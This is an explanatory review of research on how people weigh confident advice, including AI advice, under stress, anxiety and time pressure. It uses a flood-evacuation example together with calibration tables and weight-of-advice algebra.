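# Confident advice and decision-makers under stress: the evidence, and what it means for AI advisors

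## What over-trust is, and when leaning on an advisor is reasonable

Over-trust means giving advice more weight than its accuracy warrants. A pilot might over-trust a co-pilot or a cockpit alarm, and a patient might over-trust a doctor or a chatbot. Many believe that people under threat are especially prone to over-trust, and that they give the extra weight to whoever sounds most certain.

Suppose an emergency manager has twenty minutes to decide whether to clear a neighbourhood beside a rising river. The embankment holds up to 460 centimetres on the river gauge. From the gauge readings and the rainfall, she estimates that the river will peak at 440. One caller tells her it will definitely reach 480. Another says it will peak at about 450, but that this could easily be 15 centimetres out in either direction. The manager is the principal, the person who receives the advice and must decide.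 The callers are her advisors, and a forecasting program could take the place of either one. The advisors differ greatly in expressed confidence, which is how sure an advisor claims or appears to be, but she does not know whether they differ in accuracy.

The popular prediction is that she will go with the caller who has no doubts. *In Times of Global Crisis, Narcissistic Leaders Can Be Dangerous*, by leadership researchers, says that people facing uncertainty look to a leader as an anchor, and that a confident leader can be a comfort. It cites three experiments in which people chose narcissistic leaders in uncertain times despite knowing that those leaders were arrogant and exploited others. In Scientific American's *How to Resist the Lure of Overconfidence*, Cameron Anderson of the University of California, Berkeley, attributes the appeal of confident people to their looking more competent,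 even when nothing justifies their confidence.

There are really three claims here, and any one of them could be true without the others:

- People read confidence as accuracy.
- Stress strengthens that habit.
- AI advisors can set it off.

Psychologists use the term "confidence heuristic" for the habit of treating confidence as a sign of accuracy. Pescetelli and Yeung (2020), in *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, point out that the heuristic is justified to the extent that confidence does predict accuracy. Showing that people follow the more confident advisor is therefore not enough to show that they are making an error. To show that, an experimenter has to hold accuracy fixed and vary only how confident the advisor sounds.

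The claim about stress holds only if stress widens the gap between how much people rely on a certain advisor and how much they rely on a hedged one. A frightened decision-maker who leaned harder on every advisor would not support it. Researchers disagree even on the simpler question of whether stressed people take more advice. *Sleep Deprivation and Advice Taking* cites work in which anxiety increased advice taking by lowering self-esteem. But Cingl (2018), in *Social learning under acute stress*, stressed some of 140 laboratory subjects and found no change in the weight they put on what others had done.

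An AI's fluent, assured prose may convey more confidence than its answer deserves. A 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?*, treats this as plausible but notes that none of the studies it covers tested the idea directly.

### Acute stress, anxiety and time pressure

According to *Testosterone, Cortisol and Financial Risk-Taking*, people use "stress" both for a demand and for the reaction to it, and the situations they call stressful share only an unusual demand that calls for an adaptive response. Here, acute stress means the reaction, a short-lived bodily and mental response to a threat or demand. *Acute stress affects risk taking but not ambiguity aversion* describes the two systems involved. The sympathetic nervous system speeds up the heart, and a slower hormonal chain running from the brain to the adrenal glands releases cortisol into the blood. Experimenters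 often measure cortisol to check that their subjects were stressed. *From 911 to Hospital* (2026), a study of ambulance crews, distinguishes the brief, intense stress of an emergency from chronic stress, the strain that builds up over a career. It adds that whether the brief kind helps or harms performance depends on the clinician's own appraisal.

Anxiety is a feeling of apprehension that something bad may happen. It can last for weeks and may occur without a measurable rise in cortisol. Time pressure is a situation in which a deadline leaves a person less time than they would otherwise take. A chess player who is short of time may still be calm.

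In practice the three often occur together. In *How searching under time pressure impacts clinical decision making*, an experiment on clinical questions, reducing time pressure from high to low cut participants' reported stress by 42% and raised their confidence in their answers by 46%. Both figures are self-reported, so the first measures felt stress, not cortisol. But a deadline can also change how people use advice without frightening them, because checking takes time. The studies that *From 911 to Hospital* draws on fit this. People who had little time to look at a case before seeing the AI's suggestion relied on it more, and people who had enough time afterwards followed it less blindly.

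### Measuring how far advice moves people

The standard experiment on advice has a simple form. A person estimates some quantity, sees an advisor's estimate, and may then revise. Researchers summarise the revision as the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

If the manager starts at 440 centimetres, hears 480 and settles on 452, she has moved 12 of a possible 40 centimetres, which gives the advice a weight of 0.3. The weight is 0 if she ignores the advice and 1 if she adopts it fully. It can also fall outside that range. If the caller irritates her so much that she drops to 430, the weight is −0.25.

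Most people give advice less weight than they should. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) pooled 129 data sets covering 17,296 people. Participants moved their estimates 32% of the way towards the advice when the advisor's description suggested low quality, 37% when it was neutral and 48% when it suggested high quality. The usual benchmark is 50%, because the average of two independent and equally good estimates tends to beat either one. Psychologists call the shortfall egocentric discounting. Of the features the meta-analysis examined, only information suggesting the advisor's quality independently affected the overall weight people gave to advice. As Bailey and colleagues note, people therefore underuse accurate advice that looks poor and rely too heavily on inaccurate advice that looks good.

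A fixed yardstick of 50% may be too crude, since some advisors deserve more weight and some less. In *Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making*, Zonca, Giampino and colleagues (2026) instead calculated the best use participants could have made of the information available on each trial. Participants judged which way a cloud of dots was moving, stated their confidence, and then saw an artificial advisor's judgement and confidence. In the first experiment, they gave the advice an average weight of 0.36. Advice raised their accuracy from 42% to 51%, but they fell furthest below the best achievable accuracy, by 12 percentage points, when the advisor was better at the task than they were. In a second experiment, participants saw numerical accuracy figures for themselves and the advisor beforehand, and the errors persisted. This is decent evidence against over-trust as a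 general human failing, but it comes from people judging dots in a quiet room, under no threat.

Average weight of advice can be misleading. If seven people in ten ignore the advice and three adopt it fully, the mean is 0.3, even though no one moved 30% of the way. *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy* repeats an earlier warning by the psychologists Soll and Larrick about such mixtures. Weight of advice also misses changes in confidence. If the caller had told the manager 442, her estimate would hardly have changed, but she might have felt much surer of it. Experiments in *The Bad Thing About Good Advice* found this pattern. When advice from a good advisor largely matched a person's first opinion, the estimate barely changed but confidence rose significantly, which can do harm because people tend to be overconfident to begin with.

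### Calibration

Whether an advisor's confidence deserves to move anyone depends on the advisor's record. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of such statements that prove true. Here are two imaginary flood forecasters who made the same number of forecasts at each level of confidence:

| Stated confidence | Forecasts made | Came true, forecaster A | Came true, forecaster B |
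|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 50 | 30 (60%) | 25 (50%) |
| 80% | 50 | 40 (80%) | 30 (60%) |
| 95% | 40 | 38 (95%) | 28 (70%) |

Forecaster A is well calibrated, while forecaster B is overconfident, most of all when B sounds surest. A decision-maker couldn't tell this from a single phone call, because both say "95%" in the same tone of voice. B's confidence is still informative, because B is right more often at 95% than at 60%. A decision-maker who knew B's record could read B's "95%" as 70%.

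An advisor's confidence should be higher when the advisor is right than when the advisor is wrong, a property that Zonca and colleagues call metacognitive sensitivity. Good calibration doesn't guarantee this. An advisor who is right 77% of the time and attaches "77% sure" to every forecast is perfectly calibrated but gives the principal no help in picking out the bad ones. Two of the artificial advisors that Pescetelli and Yeung built for their experiments were each right in eight cases out of ten and sounded sure in five. One was right all five times it sounded sure and three of the five times it did not. The other was right four times out of five whether or not it sounded sure. Only the first gives a listener a reason to pay attention to its tone.

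### Automation bias, algorithm aversion and discernment

Over-trust in machines is called automation bias. It means following a machine's wrong advice, or missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, give the usual labels for these, errors of commission and errors of omission respectively. Algorithm aversion is the opposite fault, rejecting a machine's advice although it is better than the alternative. *Human vs. Algorithmic Auditors* (2025) describes algorithm appreciation as following identical advice more readily when it comes from an algorithm than from a person. This preference becomes over-trust only if it is unwarranted.

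*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment on automation bias by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists read mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to establish the system's credibility, then made 12 of the next 40 wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a separate randomised experiment, in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when correcting them took extra work.

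These errors would hurt people in a clinic, but a count of wrong advice followed does not show that someone relied on the advice too much. Suppose a machine is right in 98 cases out of 100, a person working alone is right in 80, and the person cannot tell when the machine is wrong. Always following the machine would produce two errors of commission, while never following it would produce twenty ordinary errors and no automation bias. Kahn and colleagues call it paradoxical that, in earlier research, people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with erratic ones. This seems less paradoxical given that a person with a reliable advisor has good reason to check less often, and so misses the rare mistake. Accident files are skewed in the same way, because investigators don't open inquiries into cases that went well.

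Good reliance depends mostly on discernment, the ability to tell good advice from bad. In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) separate discernment from the amount of reliance. They look only at cases where the human and the AI disagree, because when the two agree, we can't tell whether one followed the other. The reliance level is the share of those cases in which the person goes with the AI. A person over-relies if their level is above that of an ideally rational person with the same information, and under-relies if it is below. The researchers then divide any points the person loses into losses from relying too much or too little overall and losses from relying in the wrong cases.

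Suppose a principal and an AI disagree 100 times. The AI is right in 60 of those cases and the principal in the other 40, and careful reading of the evidence would show which are which. A perfectly discerning principal follows the AI in the right 60 cases and scores 100. A second principal also follows it 60 times but picks the cases at random, and can expect to score 52 (36 from following good advice and 16 from rejecting bad). The second principal relies on the AI the right amount but loses 48 points through poor discernment, half from following bad advice and half from ignoring good advice. A researcher who counted only the bad advice followed would report automation bias, and one who counted only the good advice ignored would report algorithm aversion. One person can easily make both errors in different cases, although Kahn and colleagues' view that strong automation bias rules out algorithm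 aversion is reasonable for a person's general attitude to machines.

This explains much of why experiments on AI advice so often seem to contradict each other. Guo and colleagues observe that in many of them, people with AI help do better than people alone but worse than the AI alone, which suggests that they rely on it too little; yet most of the lost points come from accepting its wrong answers, which the conventional definition counts as relying on it too much.

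Inconsistent terminology adds to the problem. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found three competing schemes for labelling the same behaviour. Someone who starts with a wrong answer, receives correct advice and switches to it shows "appropriate reliance" in one scheme, "correct AI reliance" in another and "beneficial over-reliance" in the third. One of the schemes also counts someone as over-reliant if they start with a wrong answer, receive the same wrong answer from the AI and keep it, even though the advice may not have affected their decision.

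### How much weight advice deserves

Deadlines seem to make people rely on machines more. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) reports a pathology experiment in which reliance on the AI rose under time limits. The researchers add that reliance is not undesirable in itself, and that experienced pathologists, who relied on the AI less, may also have passed up accurate advice. We can't call a rise in reliance over-trust without knowing how much reliance was appropriate.

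A little algebra gives an answer for simple cases. Treat each estimate of the river's peak as the truth plus a random error. Assume that the errors are unbiased, so that they average out to zero, and that the manager's errors are independent of the advisor's. If she puts weight w on the advice and 1 − w on her own estimate, the variance of her final error (the average of its square) is

(1 − w)² × own variance + w² × advisor's variance

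and this is smallest when

w = own variance / (own variance + advisor's variance)

Advice deserves more weight when the principal's own judgement is worse compared with the advisor's. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (Liu and Sinchaisri, 2026) uses this rule to model how people combine advice. *(Failure of the) Wisdom of the crowds* (2013) shows that, with several sources, each one's weight should be inversely proportional to the variance of its errors. In both works, the weights depend on the principal's belief about the variance, which may be wrong. An overconfident advisor does damage by making her underestimate the variance of its errors, so that she gives its advice too much weight.

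In this example, the advisor's errors have a standard deviation (the square root of the variance, roughly a typical error) of 15 centimetres. The manager's errors have a standard deviation of 10 centimetres when she is calm, and we assume, purely for illustration, that stress doubles it to 20. The advisor claims a standard deviation of 7.5 centimetres, half the true figure, and she believes him.

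| | Calm principal | Stressed principal |
|---|---|---|
| Variance if she ignores the advice | 100 | 400 |
| Best weight on the advice | 0.31 | 0.64 |
| Variance at the best weight | 69 | 144 |
| Weight if she believes the overstatement | 0.64 | 0.88 |
| Resulting variance | 105 | 179 |
| Excess over the best possible | 36 | 35 |

When the advisor is honest, stress raises the best weight to put on the advice from 0.31 to 0.64, so a manager who relies on it twice as much when she is frightened is right to do so. A calm manager who gives advice the same weight of 0.64 because she believes the advisor's exaggerated claims is over-trusting it. An experimenter who recorded only the weights could not tell the two managers apart.

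Compared with honest advice, the advisor's overstatement raises the variance by about 35 for both managers. The calm manager ends up with a variance of 105, slightly worse than the 100 she would have had if she had ignored the advice. The stressed manager ends up with 179, which is worse than the 144 she could have reached with an honest advisor but far better than the 400 she would face alone, so for her the advisor is still well worth listening to.

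The near tie is partly due to the choice of numbers. With the same advisor and the same false claim, the excess peaks at about 41 when the principal's own standard deviation is near 14, and falls to about 15 when her standard deviation is 40. Someone with almost no judgement of her own should lean heavily on the advisor anyway, so she loses little by leaning too heavily. Noisier judgement therefore does not generally make overstatement more dangerous.

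An overstatement does more harm when stress keeps the manager from checking it. Suppose the calm manager looks up the advisor's past forecasts, finds that they typically miss by 15 centimetres, and goes back to a weight of 0.31. Her excess falls to zero. If the stressed manager has no time to look, or does not think of it, her excess stays at 35. In this example, stress can make the overstatement more harmful only by weakening discernment or checking.

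The algebra assumed that the manager's errors are independent of her advisor's, but the two may well be reading the same gauge. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the best weight on the advice falls to 0.14 for the calm manager and rises to 0.77 for the stressed one. Shared errors also make agreement, the check people most naturally use, a less reliable test of an advisor. Pescetelli and Yeung show that when two people's errors are correlated, judging an advisor by agreement makes him look more accurate than he is.

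Stress can also lead to the opposite mistake, trusting the advisor too little. If the manager's judgement has worsened without her noticing, she may still give the advisor the weight of 0.31 that suited her when she was calm. Her variance is then 213, which is 69 above the best possible and about twice the loss that the boastful advisor caused. This is plausible because *Self-Knowledge Dim-Out* found in an experiment that acute stress makes people worse at telling their own correct decisions from their incorrect ones.

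## Experiments on how people respond to confident advisors

We need to know how calm people respond to a confident advisor before we can tell what stress adds. The usual starting point is *Intuitive evaluation of likelihood judgment producers*, by Price and Stone (2004). In three experiments, college students compared two fictional financial advisors, one reasonably well calibrated and one overconfident, who judged how likely various stocks were to rise. According to *Cheap talk and credibility*, by Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), the two advisors always predicted the same direction and were right 18 times out of 24, but the overconfident one added 15 percentage points, so that a 65% chance became 80%. The students tended to prefer the overconfident advisor in every experiment. An advisor's confidence affected how much they thought the advisor knew and, in the third experiment, how often they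 thought the advisor had been right, although the two records were identical.

This looks like the confidence heuristic, but a student who ignored confidence and only noted which advisor came closer each time could have made the same choice. Suppose that 65 of 100 stocks rise. An advisor who gives every stock a 65% chance of rising is perfectly calibrated, while one who gives every stock 80% is overconfident. The overconfident advisor comes closer on the 65 stocks that rise and misses by more on the other 35, so anyone counting who came closer would prefer the overconfident advisor by 65 to 35. Yet the calibrated advisor has the lower average squared error, 0.23 compared with 0.25, and an advisor who said 50% every time would also score 0.25.

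### When people can check the advisor

Sah and colleagues avoided this problem by asking for a quantity, so that an advisor could be close to the truth without being sure of it. In their first experiment, 184 people, mostly students, estimated the weights of ten strangers from head-and-shoulders photographs. More accurate estimates gave them a better chance of winning $100. After each estimate, they received advice from a fictional advisor who, they were told, had seen full-body photographs. For the first five photographs, the advisor named a ten-pound band and was either about 95% or about 30% sure of it. Each advisor was either right all five times or wrong all five times, by two to four bands. Participants learned the true weight after each of these photographs.

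When participants could see the advisor's record, they used it. They rated the accurate advisor's credibility at 4.00 out of 5 when he sounded sure and 3.67 when he didn't. They rated the inaccurate advisor lower when he sounded sure (2.23) than when he sounded unsure (2.84). On the last five photographs, where the advice came without any stated confidence, participants moved their estimates 84% of the way towards the advice if the advisor had been right before and 54% if he had been wrong. How sure he had sounded earlier made no significant difference to either figure. 54% seems high for an advisor who had just been wrong five times in a row, but participants' own guesses of weight from a face may not have been much better.

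In the second experiment, Sah and colleagues gave 377 people five photographs and varied whether they could find out how accurate the advisor was. Some learned it for free, some could not learn it, and some could buy the information for one ticket in the prize lottery. These are the average weights they gave the advice:

| Feedback on the advisor | Participants | Advisor sounds sure | Advisor sounds unsure |
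|---|---|---|---|
| Free | 120 | 0.72 | 0.63 |
| None | 131 | 0.93 | 0.60 |
| For a price | 126 | 0.77 | 0.54 |

The difference in the top row is not statistically significant, while the other two are. Without feedback, participants had no way to tell accurate advisors from inaccurate ones, so they gave both almost the same weight (0.77 and 0.79). They rated the confident, accurate advisor less credible when they couldn't see his record (3.54) than when they could (4.41), but moved their estimates about as far in both cases, so a survey that only asked how much they trusted him would have missed how much his advice influenced them.

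When participants had to spend tickets to get feedback, only 35% of those with a confident advisor ever bought any, compared with 53% of those with an unsure one. Someone who takes "95% sure" at face value expects the check to change nothing, so has little reason to spend a ticket on it. Sounding sure therefore makes people more likely to follow advice and removes their main reason to test it. Participants who never bought feedback gave the confident advisor a weight of 0.83 and the unsure one 0.42, while those who bought some gave each about 0.68. Participants chose whether to buy feedback, so the buyers may have been more careful to begin with.

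In an emergency, feedback on advisors' accuracy is usually missing or hard to get. In the flood example, the river will peak once, some time after the manager has decided, so she can't first check five of each caller's forecasts against what happened. She could phone around to ask about the two callers' past accuracy, but that would use up part of her twenty minutes. If she behaves like the participants in this experiment, she will spend that time checking the wrong caller, the one who admitted that he could be 15 centimetres out. An emergency service can avoid some of this by recording its advisors' accuracy in quiet years. Sah and colleagues give weather forecasters as an example of advisors whose past accuracy is easy to look up.

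Even then, a record is rarely as clear as five right or five wrong. Gaertig and Simmons (2023), in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice*, showed some participants how a forecaster had done on 15 recent baseball games before they decided whether to use its forecasts. In one experiment with 1,222 people, the forecaster was a statistical model more accurate than they were, and seeing its record made them about 5 percentage points less likely to use it. In another, with 1,076 people, seeing the record made them about 9 points more likely to use the model, perhaps because they learned from it how many hits a game usually produces. Feedback exposes a bluffer who is always wrong, but a good forecaster of something unpredictable is also visibly wrong much of the time, and people may hold this against it.

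### Why confidence is often worth following

The advisors in these experiments were designed so that their confidence was unrelated to their accuracy, but outside the laboratory people usually become more confident when they know more. Pulford, Colman and colleagues (2018) tested whether knowledge makes people more confident and therefore more persuasive in *The Persuasive Power of Knowledge*. In their first experiment, 56 students worked in pairs to match a police-style composite picture to one of nine faces. On most trials, one partner had a good likeness and the other a poor one. They could talk but could not show each other their pictures, and each partner's pay depended on both partners' choices.

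In a pilot study, 32 people saw the same kinds of picture without a partner. When the likeness was good, they chose the right face 73% of the time and were 71% confident on average in those choices. When it was poor, they were right only 7% of the time and were 38% confident in their wrong choices. Someone with no useful picture would therefore do well to defer to a partner who sounded much surer. The paired students tended to be persuaded by the partner with better evidence. The effect was much larger in a second experiment, which used geometric shapes. In a third, it was similar whether partners talked face to face or by instant messaging, which suggests that people convey confidence mostly through words and that an advisor can do so without a voice or a face.

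Pulford and colleagues limit the heuristic to people who want the same outcome. A used-car dealer may know far more about a car than the customer does, but the customer has little reason to be swayed when the dealer sounds sure it will run for another five years. The same is true of a consultant who wants another contract. The heuristic also relies on people expressing about as much confidence as they feel, which an expert with a habit of bluster doesn't do. When both conditions hold, confidence is a useful sign of knowledge, so it makes sense that Sah's participants tended to trust confident advisors, even though this served them badly in the experiment. How much harm this tendency does depends on how often confidence fails to reflect knowledge among people who advise in real emergencies, which none of these studies measured.

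### Unsure advisors and uncertain advice

An advisor's confidence is different from the certainty of the forecast, since a forecaster can be quite sure that there is a 60% chance of rain. Gaertig and Simmons (2018), in *Do People Inherently Dislike Uncertain Advice?*, separated the two in 11 studies with 4,806 participants. In most of the studies, people predicted the results of that day's basketball or baseball games, using good advice based on betting markets. Chicago Booth Review's *Why Uncertain Advice Might Be Better Than Overconfidence* (2020) gives examples of the wording. Some advisors began with "I am not sure" and others did not. Separately, the forecast might be definite (the Chicago Cubs will win), a probability (they have a 57% chance) or a range of scores.

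Participants thought less of advisors who said they were "not sure", but not of those who gave ranges or probabilities. They rated numerical probabilities above flat predictions, although a confident advisor who said "probably" did lose some credit. Participants also chose directly between two advisors. According to the economics blog post *Decision-makers don't dislike uncertain advice* (2022), 82.4% chose the second advisor when he gave an approximate probability and the first gave a flat prediction, but only 16.2% did when the advisors swapped styles. This is less at odds with Price and Stone than it might seem, because their students chose between two sets of probabilities and no one told them that a stock would definitely rise. People may well prefer high probabilities and still distrust an advisor who claims to know the result of a baseball game.

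People may like an advisor without following the advice, so Gaertig and Simmons (2023) measured behaviour in 12 studies with 17,615 participants. Participants made a forecast, then saw an advisor's best guess, either alone or with a range that had a stated chance of containing the answer. In 11 of the 12 studies, they relied on the advice more when it came with a range, though the effect was small, typically around 3 percentage points, and some of the differences were not significant on their own. In the largest sports study, participants chose a model's forecast over their own 33.1% of the time when it came with a range and 30.4% when it did not. In a study of a real emergency, 3,622 people predicted in July 2020 how many Americans would have died of Covid-19 by 1 August. They gave the advice a weight of 0.52 with a range and 0.48 without.

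These results contradict the idea that an advisor has to fake certainty to be heard. But giving a range also seems to make an advisor look competent whether or not the forecast is any good. In one of the baseball studies, the advisor's forecasts were random numbers, and adding a range still raised the share of people who followed them from 31.1% to 35.4%.

Advisors do seem to lose influence when they express their own doubt. In a master's thesis, *Confident Bastards*, Norris (2020) found that people answering trivia questions followed confidently worded advice more than hesitant advice, whether or not they liked the advisor. Trivia answers are fixed, so an advisor's doubt can only mean that the advisor doesn't know, whereas some doubt is correct about a river that hasn't peaked yet. The manager's second caller, who gives 450 centimetres and a margin of 15 without apologising for either, is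 therefore in a better position than the popular prediction suggests.

Some people even count high confidence against an advisor. *When less confident forecasts signal more expertise* (Palmeira and Heath, 2025) measured how reflective people were with the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles with tempting wrong answers. Less reflective people took high confidence as a sign of expertise. More reflective people tended to take it as a sign of incompetence and rated moderately confident forecasters as more expert, unless the situation itself looked certain. The pattern appeared for financial advice, product performance and sports. This is hard to reconcile with Price and Stone's third experiment, which suggested that people who enjoy thinking hard were more drawn to the overconfident advisor. The conflict may arise because enjoying thought and catching one's own mistakes are different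 traits, but no one seems to have measured both in the same experiment.

Palmeira and Heath also found that advisors looked more expert when their confidence varied from one forecast to the next, even if it was lower on average. Such variation is a sensible thing to look for, but people need several forecasts to see it, and a principal in an emergency may get only one.

### Answers from an AI

People working with an AI model often have no answer of their own to compare with its advice. *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) reports five experiments on this situation, with 3,132 participants. Each person faced six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a turtle in an animated film, and could decline to answer any of them. Some could consult an AI model, Step 3.5 Flash, and the researchers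 had picked questions it almost always got wrong.

In the first experiment, with 314 people, participants without AI declined to answer 36% of the questions, and those with access to it declined 6%. In a repeat with 310 people, which used prepared wrong answers, the rates were 44% and 3%. In the other three experiments, some participants gained ten cents for a right answer, lost ten for a wrong one and got nothing for declining. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically.

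| Experiment (participants) | Money at stake | Declined, no AI | Declined, with AI | Correct, no AI | Correct, with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second with prepared answers (812) | No | 17% | 1% | 28% | 10% |
| | Yes | 21% | 2% | 33% | 17% |
| Reminder before each question (843) | No | 32% | 2% | 28% | 11% |
| | Yes | 41% | 8% | 27% | 16% |
| AI answer shown automatically (853) | No | 35% | 1% | 27% | 7% |
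| | Yes | 39% | 7% | 27% | 14% |

People were more careful when money was at stake, but the effect remained. In the experiment with reminders, those who could consult the AI did so for 4.5 of the six questions when playing for money and for 5.3 when not. If both shares in the table are out of all six questions, people playing for money in that experiment would have lost an average of about 3 cents without AI and about 36 cents with it.

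The researchers measured confidence only in the experiment with 812 people. Without AI or money, participants rated their confidence at 30 out of 100 on average and answered 28% of the questions correctly, so their average confidence was about in line with their accuracy. With AI, average confidence rose to 76 and the share of correct answers fell to 10%.

The fall in "I don't know" answers could reflect sensible delegation, though Marcoccia and colleagues argue that it can't because the advice was usually wrong. Whether delegating was sensible depends on what the participants had reason to believe, and they didn't know that the researchers had chosen questions to make the AI fail. They never learned which model they were using and had no record of its accuracy. Some leading models got most of the same questions right. Someone who has no idea what colour a cartoon turtle is, and whose experience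 of chatbots is mostly good, isn't foolish to accept an answer from one. The drop in correct answers is stronger evidence of over-trust. Without money at stake, correct answers fell from 27.5% to 9.2% across the experiments, so some people must have given up answers they knew or could have worked out.

This also helps to explain why experiments on advice disagree about whether people trust it too much. In most of the studies by Gaertig and Simmons, participants had already committed to a number of their own, and they chose the advisor's forecast less than half the time, even when it came from a model more accurate than they were. In the film experiments, people could see the AI's answer before giving one, and many had no answer of their own to compare it with. People tend to discount advice when they already have an opinion and adopt it when they don't, so an experimenter can produce under-trust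 or over-trust by choosing the questions and the order of events. To confirm this, researchers would have to vary the order while keeping the questions the same.

The AI's fluency may have acted as a signal of confidence, even without any statement of confidence. In the 2018 sports studies, confident advisors often just gave their prediction, while unsure advisors added a phrase expressing doubt. An AI model that answers in plain, complete sentences therefore sounds confident by default. It also supplies detail, which can be wrong. In one answer, Step 3.5 Flash said a film character drove a 2007 Fiat 500, which supposedly reflected her practical and resourceful nature, but in the film she drives a Toyota Aygo. The speed of an answer could also mislead people. Pulford and colleagues found that the partner with better evidence typically suggested an answer first, which may have helped persuade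 the other. A chatbot replies at once whether or not it has good evidence.

This evidence makes the idea plausible, but the film experiments did not test it, because the researchers never varied how the AI's answer sounded. They list other possible causes, including trust in AI and that having any answer to hand makes it feel easier to commit to one. A scribbled note from a stranger might have had much the same effect. To test the idea, an experimenter would need to give people the same wrong answer as a single word, as a polished paragraph and with an admission of doubt, and attribute it to a person in some cases and an AI in others.

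### Small stakes and no danger

The stakes in these experiments were low. Participants in the photograph experiments competed for $100 prizes, a good Covid-19 forecast earned 25 cents, and a wrong answer about a film cost ten cents. Even that ten-cent penalty made people consult the AI less, so a decision-maker with lives at stake may not defer as readily. But higher stakes wouldn't give her any more knowledge of her own to rely on.

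The advisors were strangers, many of them invented, and most communicated in a line or two of text. A real flood forecaster has an employer and a reputation, and the manager he advises can ask how he got his figure. Most of the participants were students or paid online workers, and Sah and colleagues warn that norms about expressing confidence differ between cultures.

The most important limitation is that nobody in these experiments was in danger. The Covid-19 study came closest in subject, but its participants were filling in an online survey for one dollar, and no decision depended on their forecasts. This matters most for the encouraging results, because a frightened person may not stop to think. Weighing an advisor's record takes some thought, and so does noticing that nobody could be certain about a river that has yet to peak.

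## Experiments that add stress, anxiety or a deadline

Psychologists have proposed at least four ways stress could change how people use advice. Only one clearly predicts that frightened people will favour the advisor who sounds most confident.

Keinan (1987), in *Decision Making Under Stress*, had 101 students solve problems on a computer and threatened some of them with electric shocks. The threatened students were more likely to answer before they had looked at all the options, even though they had no time limit. If the flood manager behaves like this, she may act on the first call without hearing the second, which would favor the first caller whether or not he sounds sure.

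In *Motivated Closing of the Mind* (1996), Kruglanski and Webster describe a need for closure, a preference for almost any firm answer over continued uncertainty. Time pressure strengthens it. People in this state seize on early information and then stop listening. A caller who says the river will definitely reach 480 centimetres offers the closure that an estimate of 450 give or take 15 doesn't, so this idea fits the popular claim best. But it also implies that a manager who has already settled on 440 will ignore both callers.

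Stress may also strengthen anchoring, the tendency to start from a number and adjust too little. *Decisions Under Distress* (Kassam, Koslov and Mendes, 2009) put people through a stressful task and found that those who felt threatened adjusted less than those who felt challenged. If so, a stressed manager who has already estimated 440 should move less towards an advisor's 480, but if she hears the 480 before forming a view, she should stay closer to it.

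Finally, stress may lower people's confidence in their own judgement, which should make them rely more on every advisor. Suppose a calm manager gives the unsure caller a weight of 0.2 and the sure one 0.4, and stress raises these to 0.4 and 0.6. The gap between the two is still 0.2, but an experimenter who tested only the sure caller would see the manager rely on him more and think the popular claim was right.

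### Eight experiments on anxiety

The evidence for the self-confidence explanation comes mainly from *Anxiety, Advice, and the Ability to Discern* (Gino, Brooks and Schweitzer, 2012), which reports eight experiments with 979 participants. Brooks's doctoral dissertation, *Worry at Work* (2013), reprints them in full.

In most of the experiments, people estimated the weights of strangers in photographs or the value of coins in jars, with a small bonus for accuracy. The researchers used methods unrelated to the task to make some of them anxious. These participants watched a film clip of a climbing accident, listened to the theme from *Psycho* or wrote about a time when they had felt very anxious. The others watched a clip of fish on the Great Barrier Reef, listened to Handel or wrote about their usual evenings. In Experiment 3, participants instead received a handwritten note recommending one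 of five answers to a maths problem. The problem was so hard that none of the 35 people in a pilot study solved it in the three minutes allowed.

The last column of the table gives the co-authors' later answers to Many Co-Authors, an audit of who handled the data.

| Experiment (participants) | Outcome | Calm | Anxious | Gino involved in data collection? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (102) | Asked for advice | 72% | 90% | Yes |
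| | Weight of advice, among those who asked | 0.39 | 0.55 | |
| 2 (127) | Weight of advice | Lower | Higher | Yes |
| 3 (79) | Chose the recommended answer | 41% | 68% | Yes |
| 4 (122) | Weight of advice | 0.36 | 0.61 | Don't know |
| 5a (103) | Rating out of 7: reasonable / unreasonable advice | 5.4 / 3.9 | 5.6 / 5.3 | Don't know |
| 5b (189) | Weight of unreasonable advice, compared with reasonable | Lower | About the same | Yes |
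| 5c (118) | Weight of advice: advisor right 80% / 50% of the time | 0.34 / 0.11 | 0.56 / 0.60 | Don't know |
| 6 (139) | Weight of advice: advisor without / with a conflict of interest | 0.34 / 0.15 | 0.58 / 0.61 | Yes |

Experiment 2 also included people who had watched a clip of a man being treated unfairly. They became angry and took less advice than calm people did, so unpleasant feelings in general can't explain the results. Anxious people reported less confidence in their own judgement, and this statistically accounted for much of their greater use of advice. In Experiment 4, they were also slower at a colour-naming task, but this didn't predict how much advice they took, which is some evidence that they weren't relying on advice because they couldn't think clearly. The researchers measured self-confidence but did not manipulate it, so something else may have both lowered confidence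 and increased reliance on advice.

The anxious participants in Experiment 1 probably gained by taking more advice, because the advice was within 5% of the true weight. The evidence of harm comes from the last four experiments, where calm people distinguished better advice from worse and anxious people mostly didn't. That difference between the groups was statistically significant in Experiments 5a and 5c and fell just short of significance in the main analyses of 5b and 6.

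Even in Experiment 5c, it is unclear whether the anxious participants did worse. The weaker advisor was supposedly right half the time, where "right" meant within 25 cents of the true value. In a pilot study for the coin task, guesses averaged about $2.30 too low, with a standard deviation of roughly $3.80. If guesses follow a bell curve, an ordinary person would come within 25 cents only about 4% of the time. Both advisors were therefore supposedly far more accurate than the people they advised, and the weaker one probably deserved much more than the 0.11 that calm participants gave him. The anxious participants were worse at telling the two advisors apart, but their overall level of reliance was probably more sensible.

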